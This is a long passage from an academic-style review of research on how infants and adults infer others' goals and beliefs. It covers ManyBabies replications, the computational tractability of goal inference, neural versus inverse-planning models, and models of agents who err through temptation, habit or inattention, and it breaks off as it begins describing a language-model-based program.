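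Other tests based on anticipatory looks have had similar problems. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports a large preregistered attempt to repeat four influential tasks, only one of which replicated reliably. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) gave another task to the same 185 children at ages two, three and four, and did not find the original effect at any age. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* describes two further studies with more realistic scenes, but simpler explanations could still account for most of the looking.

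ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, therefore began with an easier question. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, asked whether observers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't. They analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, tested in 37 laboratories, and from 703 adults.

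Zimmer, a member of the team, includes the full study in her thesis. Viewers watched a bear chase a mouse, which ran through a forked tunnel and hid in a box near one of the tunnel's two exits. While the bear was in the tunnel, researchers recorded which exit the viewers looked at. Over four practice trials, toddlers and adults looked more at the exit nearest the mouse. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear saw both moves in the knowledge condition but neither in the ignorance condition. It then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds.

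The team's statistical model gives these estimates of the share of looking at the two exits that went to the one near the mouse:

| Viewers | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Toddlers | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Adults looked more at the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was, whereas toddlers looked there more when the bear did not know. Neither the toddlers' age nor how well they had anticipated the bear in the practice trials explained this. The two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the bear was also away for longer in the ignorance condition.

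Toddlers may have looked towards where they knew the mouse was. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, 18-month-olds waiting for a hidden object to appear looked at its real location regardless of what an agent believed. This tendency could explain why toddlers looked at the mouse's side in both conditions, but not why they did so more when the bear was ignorant. The same possibility also weakens the practice trials as evidence that toddlers anticipate goals, because the bear's goal and the mouse were always on the same side.

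The adult result only partly fits inverse planning. A bear that doesn't know where the mouse went should be equally likely to choose either exit, so an ideal observer would look at both about equally. But adults looked more at the wrong exit, as if they expected an ignorant agent to make a mistake.

The study did not test false belief, which the team left for a later stage. Passing such a test would not settle whether children represent beliefs. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* raises the possibility that children only track what someone has seen and follow a rule that seeing means knowing. A child with this rule can tell an informed agent from an uninformed one without representing the content of a false belief. The food-truck model has to represent the content of the student's belief, because the student walks round the building looking for a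 particular truck.

Scott cites success in many situations and kinds of response, not only anticipatory looks. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, adds three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers judged helpers by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location made the help useless. The large replications have tested only some of these methods, so early false-belief understanding remains possible. The evidence for early reasoning about goals and costs is stronger, because it comes from several designs that exclude different simple rules as explanations. But most of those studies are small, and none of the efficiency experiments described here has been tested on the scale of ManyBabies.

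### Do infants prefer helpers?

Woo's experiments assume that toddlers favour agents who mean to help. The classic evidence for such a preference is a 2007 study in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. At six and ten months, infants mostly reached for the helper. To choose the helper because it had helped, they would have to infer the climber's goal and recognise that another agent was acting to support it, as in the later *Help or Hinder* model.

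Critics pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and suggested that infants liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested bouncing against social cues. She argued that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin and found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

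ManyBabies then ran a much larger test, which Lucca, Yuen and colleagues reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed the results of 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw the characters push an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist.

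Their result applies to the hill scene and to infants' reaching. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that slightly older infants looked more at the helper in a scene with a ball. Reaching may be a noisier measure than looking because it gives only one choice per infant.

Infants might understand helping even if they showed no preference at all. An infant could work out that one character is trying to get the climber up the hill and have no interest in either of them, just as a viewer can infer that the student wants Mexican food even if the viewer doesn't want any.

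## Fast recognition without a planner: computing cost, rival models and brain imaging

People can usually see within a few seconds that one figure is chasing another or helping it. A program that inverts a planner needs far more computation to reach the same answer, because it has to compute a separate plan for each explanation it considers. The wall example had only two goals and two routes. Suppose an observer of the hungry student distinguishes ten strengths of liking for each of the three trucks, and ten degrees of belief that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, and the program has to work out what a sensible student would do under each. A fourth truck raises the number to 100,000. Each plan also takes more computation when the agent cannot see the whole map, because the plan has to allow for what the agent might find out on the way.

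If people understand actions by inverting a planner, then either everyday scenes keep the calculation small or people manage without doing it in full.

### When goal inference is tractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The time needed to solve these problems typically grows exponentially, for example as 2ⁿ. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference with a machine that performs 100,000 steps a second. An input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds if the time grows as n², and about 357 years if it grows as 2ⁿ. With exponential growth, a machine twice as fast could only handle an input of size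 51 in the same 357 years.

Blokpoel (2010) showed in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that the maze models M1, M2 and M3 are tractable. Each step of the agent's path depends directly on only a few other variables, so a program can work along the path, handling at most six variables at once. But Blokpoel thought the models were tractable partly because the experiments were so simple. In particular, they do not let an agent pursue several separate goals at the same time. In his example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. If an agent may have or lack each of 20 goals, there are more than a million possible combinations.

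A problem with many possible combinations can still be easy, because an algorithm might skip most of them. To show that inferring multiple goals is hard, Blokpoel therefore translated the known NP-hard problem 3SAT into a problem of goal inference. 3SAT starts with a list of conditions such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. Blokpoel turned each variable into a goal that the agent may or may not have, and each condition into an observed action that the agent takes only if its goals meet that condition. Any set of goals that explains all the actions then solves the original 3SAT problem. A fast general method for inferring multiple goals would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

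Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, then looked for restrictions that would make the problem tractable. They considered five quantities. Three are the number of actions the observer sees, the number of actions available to the agent at each step, and the number of goals the agent pursues at once. The fourth is the number of options for each goal, which is three if the son's hunger can be great, moderate or slight. The fifth is ambiguity, which is one minus the probability of the best explanation.

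| Quantities kept small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions, simultaneous goals | No |
| Observed actions, available actions, options per goal | No |
| Simultaneous goals, options per goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity, options per goal | Yes |

The first two rows show that even a short, simple scene can be hard to interpret. These results cover only the backward step from actions to goals. The proofs take as given how probable each action is under each goal, so working out the plans requires additional computation.

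In the laboratory experiments, the experimenters gave viewers a short list of goals and options. Outside the laboratory, something else has to keep the numbers small. Zeppi and Blokpoel examined the hypothesis that culture does this, because imitation, teaching and shared norms make behaviour easier to interpret. They found it plausible that culture limits how many things people do, how many goals they pursue at once and how ambiguous their behaviour is. However, both of the tractable cases also need few options per goal, and they knew of no cultural mechanism that would ensure this. Some mental process might instead select a few relevant goals before the inference begins, but they note that selecting what is relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem.

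Defenders of inverse planning can reply that a computational-level theory allows for approximation. People might consider only a sample of explanations, or plan only a few steps ahead. Blokpoel objects that approximating the most probable explanation is also NP-hard in general. Blokpoel also argues that if people approximate, the approximation is the more accurate model of what they do, so researchers should describe it and show that it is fast enough.

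The reply preserves the claim that people's conclusions resemble an ideal observer's, at least in the scenes that experimenters have tested. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and everyday scenes may rarely be among them. But this defence is informative only if researchers say which scenes are easy. For the related problem of how people understand each other's signals so quickly, *Intentional communication* proposes finding the conditions under which a model becomes tractable, then testing whether people are fast under those conditions.

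Blokpoel predicts that people inferring goals will become slow or inaccurate when an agent has many simultaneous goals and its behaviour is also ambiguous. If they stay fast and accurate, either the model is wrong or some other restriction makes their task easier. Most of the studies described so far correlated a model's answers with people's ratings and did not measure how long people took, so they cannot test this prediction.

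### Judging a relationship from what is visible

People may also recognise some interactions without a planner. To test this, Malik and Isik (2023) built a neural network called SocialGNN in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. It is bottom-up, meaning it makes judgements from visible features without forming hypotheses about anyone's mind. The simple motion heuristics in the maze and food-truck studies were also bottom-up, but SocialGNN uses much richer information.

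Malik and Isik used 500 animations from the PHASE collection, made in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. In each, two creatures move among walls and landmarks and can push or carry two objects. A planner and a physics simulator generated the movements from goals such as taking an object to a landmark or helping the other creature, so the creatures' actions really were planned.

SocialGNN receives each video frame as a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point represents one of the two creatures or two objects, and includes its position, velocity, angle, size and whether it is a creature or an object. A line joins two points if the things they represent are touching. The network also receives the positions of the walls and landmarks, but no goals or beliefs. It combines the features of the two things joined by each line, carries the result forward from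 frame to frame, and classifies the creatures' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial at the end of the video.

The training labels came from 308 participants, after exclusions. Each video received at least ten ratings, and the most common one became its label. The participants knew only that they were watching "creatures", not that the creatures were pursuing particular goals. Their ratings often differed from what the programmers had specified. Of the 296 videos in which the creatures had neutral goals, people rated 80 as friendly and 120 as adversarial. For example, the creatures could seem to be cooperating if both had the goal of taking the blue ball to the green landmark.

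Malik and Isik compared SocialGNN with SIMPLE, an inverse-planning program. SIMPLE proposes goals and a relationship for the two creatures, simulates how they would move, compares these movements with the video, then revises its proposals and simulates again. On the 400 standard videos, Malik and Isik repeatedly trained SocialGNN on 300 and tested it on the other 100. SocialGNN predicted people's most common rating more accurately than SIMPLE did, and almost as well as people agreed with each other. SIMPLE was more accurate on 100 further videos with new layouts and goals, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power, measured by running time and memory.

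SocialGNN's lead on the standard videos is partly due to how the test was scored. SocialGNN had learned from people's ratings, and SIMPLE had not. If SIMPLE correctly recovered a neutral goal in one of the 200 videos that people had rated otherwise, its answer was counted as wrong. Scoring against people's ratings is reasonable if the aim is to model observers, but it means the result does not show that SocialGNN is better at inferring what an actor wants. SIMPLE's lead on the new layouts fits the earlier finding that a planner helps most when an observer has to apply a goal to an unfamiliar route.

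Accuracy depends only on the most common rating. To compare the models in more detail, Malik and Isik took every pair of videos and measured how differently people had rated them. They did the same with each model's output and correlated the two sets of differences. A model scores well if its output differs most between the videos that people rated most differently.

| Measure | Standard videos | New layouts and goals |
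|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN and people | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SIMPLE and people | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SocialGNN and SIMPLE | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SocialGNN and people, controlling for SIMPLE | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SIMPLE and people, controlling for SocialGNN | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The last two rows measure unique variance, the part of people's judgements that one model predicts and the other does not. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two models with people, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then the correlation unique to the first model is:

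(r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √(1 − r₁₂²)

For the new layouts, this gives (0.51 − 0.51 × 0.40) / √(1 − 0.16) = 0.33, which agrees with the table apart from rounding. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so each model alone accounts for about 26% of the variation in how differently people rated the pairs. About 15% is common to both models and 11% is unique to each, so together they account for about 37%. Malik and Isik conclude that people judge these videos with a combination of perceptual and mentalistic strategies.

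A network that received the same features as SocialGNN but without the graph structure predicted people's ratings less well, and adding information about which things were touching did not help. SocialGNN also did worse without the graph's links between creatures and objects, so whether two creatures look friendly or hostile depends partly on what they do with the same ball.

Malik and Isik then trained versions of SocialGNN on clips from 299 YouTube videos, using the graph's lines to represent who was looking at what. These versions outperformed similar networks without a graph but remained far below human level. SIMPLE could not run on these clips because it needs a simulator of the scene and cannot work directly from images.

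SocialGNN is good evidence that a network can make this judgement from visible relations, without a planner. But it outputs only one of three labels. It does not identify which object a creature wanted or what the creature believed, and it cannot predict the creature's route if a wall moves. Malik and Isik themselves think that people need mental models to understand why two people are fighting. A network that recognises a fight therefore has not replaced the food-truck model, which must infer that the student expected a Mexican truck behind the building.

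### Both models and the same brain regions

In the brain, the posterior superior temporal sulcus responds when people see others interacting. The nearby temporoparietal junction responds when people think about what others believe. One hypothesis is that the first region quickly recognises, for example, that A is chasing B, and the second then works out whether A wants to harm B or is playing a game.

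Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, tested this hypothesis with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. They say they know of no earlier study that compared an inverse-planning model with brain responses. They scanned 29 adults and excluded four. The other 25 watched 50 ten-second videos from the PHASE set with new layouts, most of them five times each, and paid attention to the relationship between the creatures. The researchers located the sulcus region in each person by comparing responses to moving figures that did and did not interact, and the junction region by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs.

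They compared the models with the brain in the same way that Malik and Isik had compared them with people's ratings. For each pair of videos, they measured how much the pattern of activity in a region differed, and correlated these differences with the differences in each model's output. They registered their design and main analyses before analysing the data, and expected SocialGNN to be the best match for the sulcus and SIMPLE to be the best match for the junction.

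In the right hemisphere, SocialGNN and SIMPLE both matched activity in the sulcus and the junction, with no significant difference between the models. Each model also explained variance in both regions that the other did not. This remained true after the researchers removed the small area where the two regions overlapped in some people. The movement in the videos could not account for the matches either. In the left hemisphere, both models matched the sulcus, but only SocialGNN significantly matched the junction.

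The researchers chose the 50 videos so that each model agreed well with people's ratings but little with the other model. The correlation between the models was 0.27 across these videos, compared with 0.40 across the full set of 100. This smaller overlap makes their contributions easier to tell apart, but it also increases the variance that each model explains alone. The study can therefore show that both contributions exist, but not how large they are in ordinary scenes.

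Malik and colleagues conclude that both regions combine bottom-up and inverse-planning computations. This goes further than the evidence, because the method compares patterns of similarity, not the steps that produce them. SIMPLE was represented by only three numbers per video, its probabilities for a friendly, neutral and adversarial relationship. Any other process that produced the same probabilities would match the brain equally well. When the researchers instead used the distances between SIMPLE's simulated movements and the observed ones, which are closer to its internal workings, the match was significantly worse. They suggest that these distances represented the model poorly. That may be so, but the support for inverse planning still comes only from SIMPLE's final probabilities.

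A region could also match a model because it receives a conclusion reached elsewhere in the brain. People's ratings correlated with activity in both regions, and each model predicts part of those ratings. SIMPLE also significantly matched the right early visual cortex, which few researchers would take as evidence that this area simulates plans. Malik and colleagues raise the related possibility that each region specialises in one kind of computation and passes its results to the other so quickly that fMRI cannot separate the two.

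An exploratory analysis divided each video into five two-second windows. SocialGNN's unique match rose and then fell, while SIMPLE's increased gradually towards the end. The difference between these patterns was significant in the right sulcus (p < 0.001) but not in the right junction (p = 0.062). This suggests a fast bottom-up process followed by slower inference. But the relationship between the creatures may also become clearer as a video goes on, so the later match with SIMPLE could reflect better evidence.

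### A quick guess and a slower check

Amortised inference could explain how people get the benefits of a planner without running one each time. Most of the computation happens during training, when a planner generates many examples of behaviour from known goals and beliefs, and a network learns to infer the goals and beliefs from the behaviour. The trained network then answers in a single pass, without the planner. In familiar scenes, its answers would be close to those of the slow calculation, so researchers who recorded only answers could mistake it for an inverse planner. In unfamiliar scenes it might go wrong, and the observer would have to fall back on slower simulation.

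In another version, the fast pass only proposes explanations and the planner checks them. SIMPLE already does this, using a trained bottom-up model to shortlist the hypotheses it simulates, so Malik and her colleagues were comparing a bottom-up network with a hybrid, not with a pure planner. For future models, they suggest either using bottom-up recognition to supply the prior for inverse planning or having the two repeatedly correct each other.

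A shortlist could also help with the complexity problem by keeping the number of options per goal small. If the fast pass proposed five goals out of a thousand, the planner would need to make only five plans. But the planner cannot find the right goal if it is not on the list, and no fast network can make good proposals in every case unless NP-hard problems are easier than computer scientists believe. If people work this way, they should be fast in the kinds of scene they have learned from and make systematic mistakes in some others.

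The evidence so far fits amortised inference and two independent systems equally well. With two independent systems, the visual system would learn from experience which movements go with friendly or hostile behaviour, and a separate system would reason about minds when there is time. This resembles the dual-process theories that Malik and Isik discuss, which distinguish fast perceptual processes from slow, effortful ones. Under either account, each model would explain unique variance, and processing would shift from early recognition to later inference.

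The two accounts differ over where the fast system gets its knowledge, which an experiment could test. Researchers could tell viewers that a species of alien can walk through blue walls, then have them infer the goals of many such aliens without time pressure or feedback. A second group would learn the same rule and watch the same scenes, but count the aliens' steps instead. Both groups would then have under a second to judge the aliens' goals in new scenes with blue walls. If slow reasoning trains the fast system, the first group's quick judgements should reflect the new rule more than the second group's. If the systems are independent, the two groups should do equally well, because they have seen the same movements.

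The version in which the fast pass only proposes explanations needs a different test. Researchers could show viewers a scene in which the visible movements suggest the wrong goal, and give them unlimited time. If the slow system can only check what the fast pass proposes, many viewers should fail to think of the right goal but accept it as soon as someone mentions it. Extra time alone should be enough for viewers to find the right goal if the slow system can generate its own candidates.

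## Agents that make mistakes: where the assumption of rationality fails

Observers can be wrong about the person they are watching, whether they invert a planner in full or rely on a learned shortcut. Baker and colleagues conceded in 2017 that people may assume others act rationally even when they do not. The food-truck scenes could not reveal this error because they had no real actor. A model that closely fits viewers' ratings might still be poor at predicting where a real student would eat lunch.

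### Random slips and repeated lapses

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that softmax choice treats mistakes as random noise, not as the result of a systematic bias. Random mistakes go in different directions, so an observer can average them out over many observations. A bias pushes choices the same way each time, so further observation makes the observer more confident in the wrong explanation.

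Suppose that on three evenings a woman leaves work, walks towards a café, and goes into a pastry shop on the way. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that she values a meal at the café at 8 and a pastry at 4, or the reverse. If we set β = 0.5 and ignore the effort of walking, she enters the shop with probability 0.12 if she prefers the café and 0.88 if she prefers pastries. After three evenings the observer is 99.8% sure that she prefers pastries.

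But she may prefer the café and still give in when the pastries are in front of her. Psychologists often model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay before the reward and k is the person's impatience. Suppose k = 1, the shop is six steps from her office, and the café is three steps further on. When she sets off, the meal is worth 8/10 = 0.8 and the pastry 4/7 = 0.57. At the shop door, the meal is worth 8/4 = 2 and the pastry 4. She now enters with probability 0.73, although her tastes have not changed.

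If the observer gives all three explanations the same prior, their probabilities become:

| Explanation | After three evenings | After she chooses the café in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pastries | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Prefers the café, slips at random | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Prefers the café, gives in to temptation | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The last column adds a hypothetical fourth evening, on which she has to choose before leaving the office and picks the café. A woman who prefers pastries would make that choice with probability 0.12, and one who gives in to temptation with probability 0.53. An observer who didn't consider the third explanation would still be 98% sure that she prefers pastries, and would have to dismiss her choice on the fourth evening as a mistake.

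Assuming a less reliable agent only delays the error. With β = 0.1, the observer who considers just two explanations is 77% sure of the pastry explanation after three evenings and 98% sure after ten. A low β is still a sensible precaution when data are scarce. In small grid worlds, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it better to underestimate an agent's rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

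Getting β wrong is fairly harmless. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it only rescales the inferred rewards, so the order of the agent's preferences stays the same. In the pastry example, however, the observer gets the order wrong.

Softmax mistakes can be useful to an observer, because how often someone picks a worse option shows how much worse they consider it. Without such a rule, an observer can infer much less from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning, and assumes only that its average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. Its actions eventually reveal its favourite action in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the rest. The paper also points out that a perfect softmax agent would need to know the exact value of every action,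 which is a strange requirement for a model of human error.

### Inferring temptation and false belief

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer that can infer lapses. It describes an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its noise, its impatience k, and whether it foresees its own impatience. The expected utility of action a in state s, viewed from a delay d, is:

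EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The second term averages over what the agent expects to happen next, including its own next choice a′. A naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh things as it does now, with the delay still counted from the present. It expects to walk past the shop, so it takes the short route. A sophisticated agent knows that its later self will count the delay from zero, foresees that it would give in, and takes a longer street to avoid the shop. The program calculates how probable the observed walks are for each agent in a grid of possible agents, then applies Bayes' rule.

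In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, by the long way round. When the program allowed for time-inconsistent choices, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Without that allowance, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. That margin includes 50%, so the result does not show that most people infer a lapse, in which the agent acts against its own preference. It does count against the idea that people take the most frequent choice as the favourite, since that rule would pick doughnuts.

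People's explanations depended heavily on what they already knew about the agent. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent walk to the café twice and learned that it knew the area. They then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a puzzling walk. Another 71 people, who had no such history and wrote explanations in their own words, more often said that the agent preferred one branch of the doughnut shop to another or did not know which places were open. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

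Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard for correct answers, arguing that people are good at reading others in simple, familiar settings. The agent in the pictures had no real preferences to check those judgements against. The results therefore show that observers allow for lapses. The researchers named finding a better standard as a priority.

### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

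Some mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. For example, a maze might have a gem behind two locked doors, with each key opening only one door. An agent with one key opens the first door and gets stuck at the second, because it has used up its key and can no longer reach the remaining keys. An agent that plans the whole route first would collect enough keys before opening the first door.

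Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each time it plans, it draws a random budget η, the number of positions it will consider before it stops searching. Very small and very large budgets are rare. It then chooses which position to explore next with probability:

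P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Here f adds the cost of reaching position s to a rough estimate of the distance left to goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. In the maze, the estimate ignores locked doors, so an agent that searches only briefly heads for the gem without enough keys, while one that searches longer may discover that it needs more.

To infer the goal, the observer's program keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the program extends only the plans that have run out of steps. It gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and from time to time it discards guesses with low weight and copies those with high weight. It can also revive a discarded goal if the agent starts moving towards it.

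This method also makes inverse planning faster, because the observer only has to compute short plans when the agent plans only a few steps ahead. In the gem mazes it took 0.86 seconds per step on average. A standard program that tried to compute a full softmax plan for every goal took 154 seconds and did no better than guessing among the three gems.

In a small pilot study, eight people watched ten of these sequences, and the program's inferences correlated with their average judgements at 0.89. A softmax planner reached only 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the routes in advance. Its noise level was preset, so a poor setting may explain part of the gap.

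Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also collected 30 action sequences from each of five people. Three-quarters of the way through a sequence, the program's leading guess was the person's true goal 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a task with lettered blocks. These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about whether the five people planned the way the model does, because the program did about equally well on perfectly planned maze sequences (80%) and the researchers did not report how a softmax planner would have done on the human ones.

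### Recognising a goal from a failed attempt

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* adds two more kinds of error to the limited-search planner. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear" with lettered blocks. It may also carry out a good plan badly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. The researchers tested the extended model on judgements from 18 people who watched the gem mazes and 27 who watched the blocks.

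When the agent in the maze wasted its key on the first door, viewers recognised at once that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see it would never reach it. The softmax model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, which the agent could reach without any keys. In the spelling task, people took "paer" for an attempt at "pear", while the softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it was fewer moves away. Across all 16 animations in each task, the extended model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86, higher than those of any rival model.

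However, softmax did well when a mistake was brief. In the mazes, it fitted people's judgements of single false steps slightly better than the extended model did. In the spelling task, it worked even for short-sighted plans, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. An observer needs a separate account of bad planning mainly when a bad plan has lasting consequences.

The researchers fitted the parameters to the same judgements they used to calculate the correlations, but the extended model still outperformed the softmax model under almost all the settings they tried. People apparently made these inferences without always noticing the mistakes. When asked afterwards about the spelling task, 70% of them noticed that something had gone wrong, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

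### Habits

A person who follows a habit may ignore a better option even with plenty of time to think. In one experiment, Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. A common explanation is that planning uses a model of each action's results, whereas a habit relies on a stored record of how rewarding the action has been. That record doesn't change until the animal experiences the new result. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* likens such habits to look-up tables.

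In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether observers allow for habit. They showed 264 people a map on which a man took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94% expected him to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who saw eight. Yet Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half the shortcuts that became available.

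The two studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that observers expect more rationality than actors show, and it comes from navigation, where Baker and colleagues thought people might plan well. A model that perfectly reproduced the observers' predictions would also overestimate the walkers' rationality.

Observers have some idea of habits but apply it unevenly. When the question mentioned habits, people thought the old route was more likely after more days of commuting, but they never rated it much above an even chance, even after 100 days. When the question left out the word, the number of days had no reliable effect.

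People were more likely to expect a habit in a different story. A man learns that his new office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise, which is how he turns the knobs at home. On a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise), observers' average prediction was 41, so they leaned slightly towards expecting him to jam the door. The average fell to 33 if he was in a rush and rose to 64 if he hesitated first. A planner with the same knowledge as the man would turn the knob clockwise in every version.

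### What a driver fails to notice

People also make mistakes because they attend to only part of a scene. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability that the driver uses picture C in situation s is:

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

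V(C) measures how well the driver would do in reality by planning with that picture, and n(C) is the number of objects in it, which stands for mental effort. H(C) is the driver's bias. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The driver then plans as well as possible within the picture.

The program is given what the driver wants and infers the driver's biases. For each possible set of biases, it adds up the probability of the observed drive over all the pictures the driver might have had in mind. It then selects the set that makes the drive most probable, without using a prior.

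In a small grid world, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer those biases from the drivers' behaviour. This worked well for biases about ice and traffic cones but less well for biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom affects what they do. In this model, biases about the most serious dangers are therefore among the hardest to detect.

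Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a model of a fully attentive driver could explain the same behaviour by inferring unusual rewards. The simulated driver tended to ignore ice and drove over two icy patches about equally often. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the modelled driver's noise and patience, but the best version mostly visited only one of the patches and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An attentive driver who likes ice allows for skidding, and so behaves differently from one who has not thought about the ice. The researchers chose this scene to show that such failures can happen, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

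A more realistic test used ten traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. A neural network simulated 215 drivers, with all but one of the other vehicles hidden from it. From about 12 minutes of driving per driver, the program reliably recovered three biases concerning how other vehicles were moving. But the simulated drivers followed the same model of attention that the program assumed, so the result shows only that the method can work if people attend to the road in this way. The simulated drivers also kept the same picture of the scene throughout each drive, whereas real drivers notice new things along the way.

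### Different explanations of the same acts

Different mixtures of goal, belief and bias can explain the same behaviour. The woman who stops for pastries may like them best, may give in to temptation, or may wrongly think the café is closed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone, even when observed in many environments, cannot determine how much of it comes from a person's rewards and how much from the way she plans. For example, someone who always picks the option she likes best acts just like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks the one she likes least. Favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because a simplicity prior cannot rule out some explanations that are badly wrong about what the person wants. Observers can narrow the possibilities by finding out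 what the woman could see and already knew, what she chooses when the temptation is far away, how often she has done the same thing before, how long she hesitated and what she says about it. They must still assume something about how this evidence relates to her values, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake.

### How far a rational planner describes actors

A rational planner is a useful first approximation of how people walk to places and reach for things. Walls and distances limit everyone's options, the effort each option takes is easy to see, and many mistakes are small enough for softmax noise to account for. But there is little direct evidence for this, and the five people in the gem mazes are too few to confirm it. The overlooked shortcuts suggest that even for these tasks, the approximation is better at identifying where someone is going than at predicting their route once they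 have a familiar one.

The approximation is weaker where the same error recurs, as with temptation, habit or repeatedly failing to notice something. It may still predict such behaviour well, because the error is regular. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model that infers a strong liking for cigarettes will usually predict this person's behaviour tomorrow correctly while misidentifying what they value.

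## Programs that combine inverse planning with language models

An inverse-planning program needs a description of a situation to explain what people do in it. Baker and colleagues wrote the description for the food trucks by hand, and a program about a florist would need new objects, actions and goals. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) notes that such programs are hard to apply to open-ended instructions in ordinary language because they depend on hand-written goals and rules.

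Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can supply some of these parts because they have learned a lot about everyday situations. In the food-sharing study, for example, Llama 3.3 listed what else the two people might have done. Newer programs use the language model for more of the parts and differ mainly in whether it also replaces the planner.

### LIRAS: a language model writes the problem and a planner solves it

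Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, describe a program called LIRAS. It receives the written instructions and pictures that human participants see, and works in four steps:

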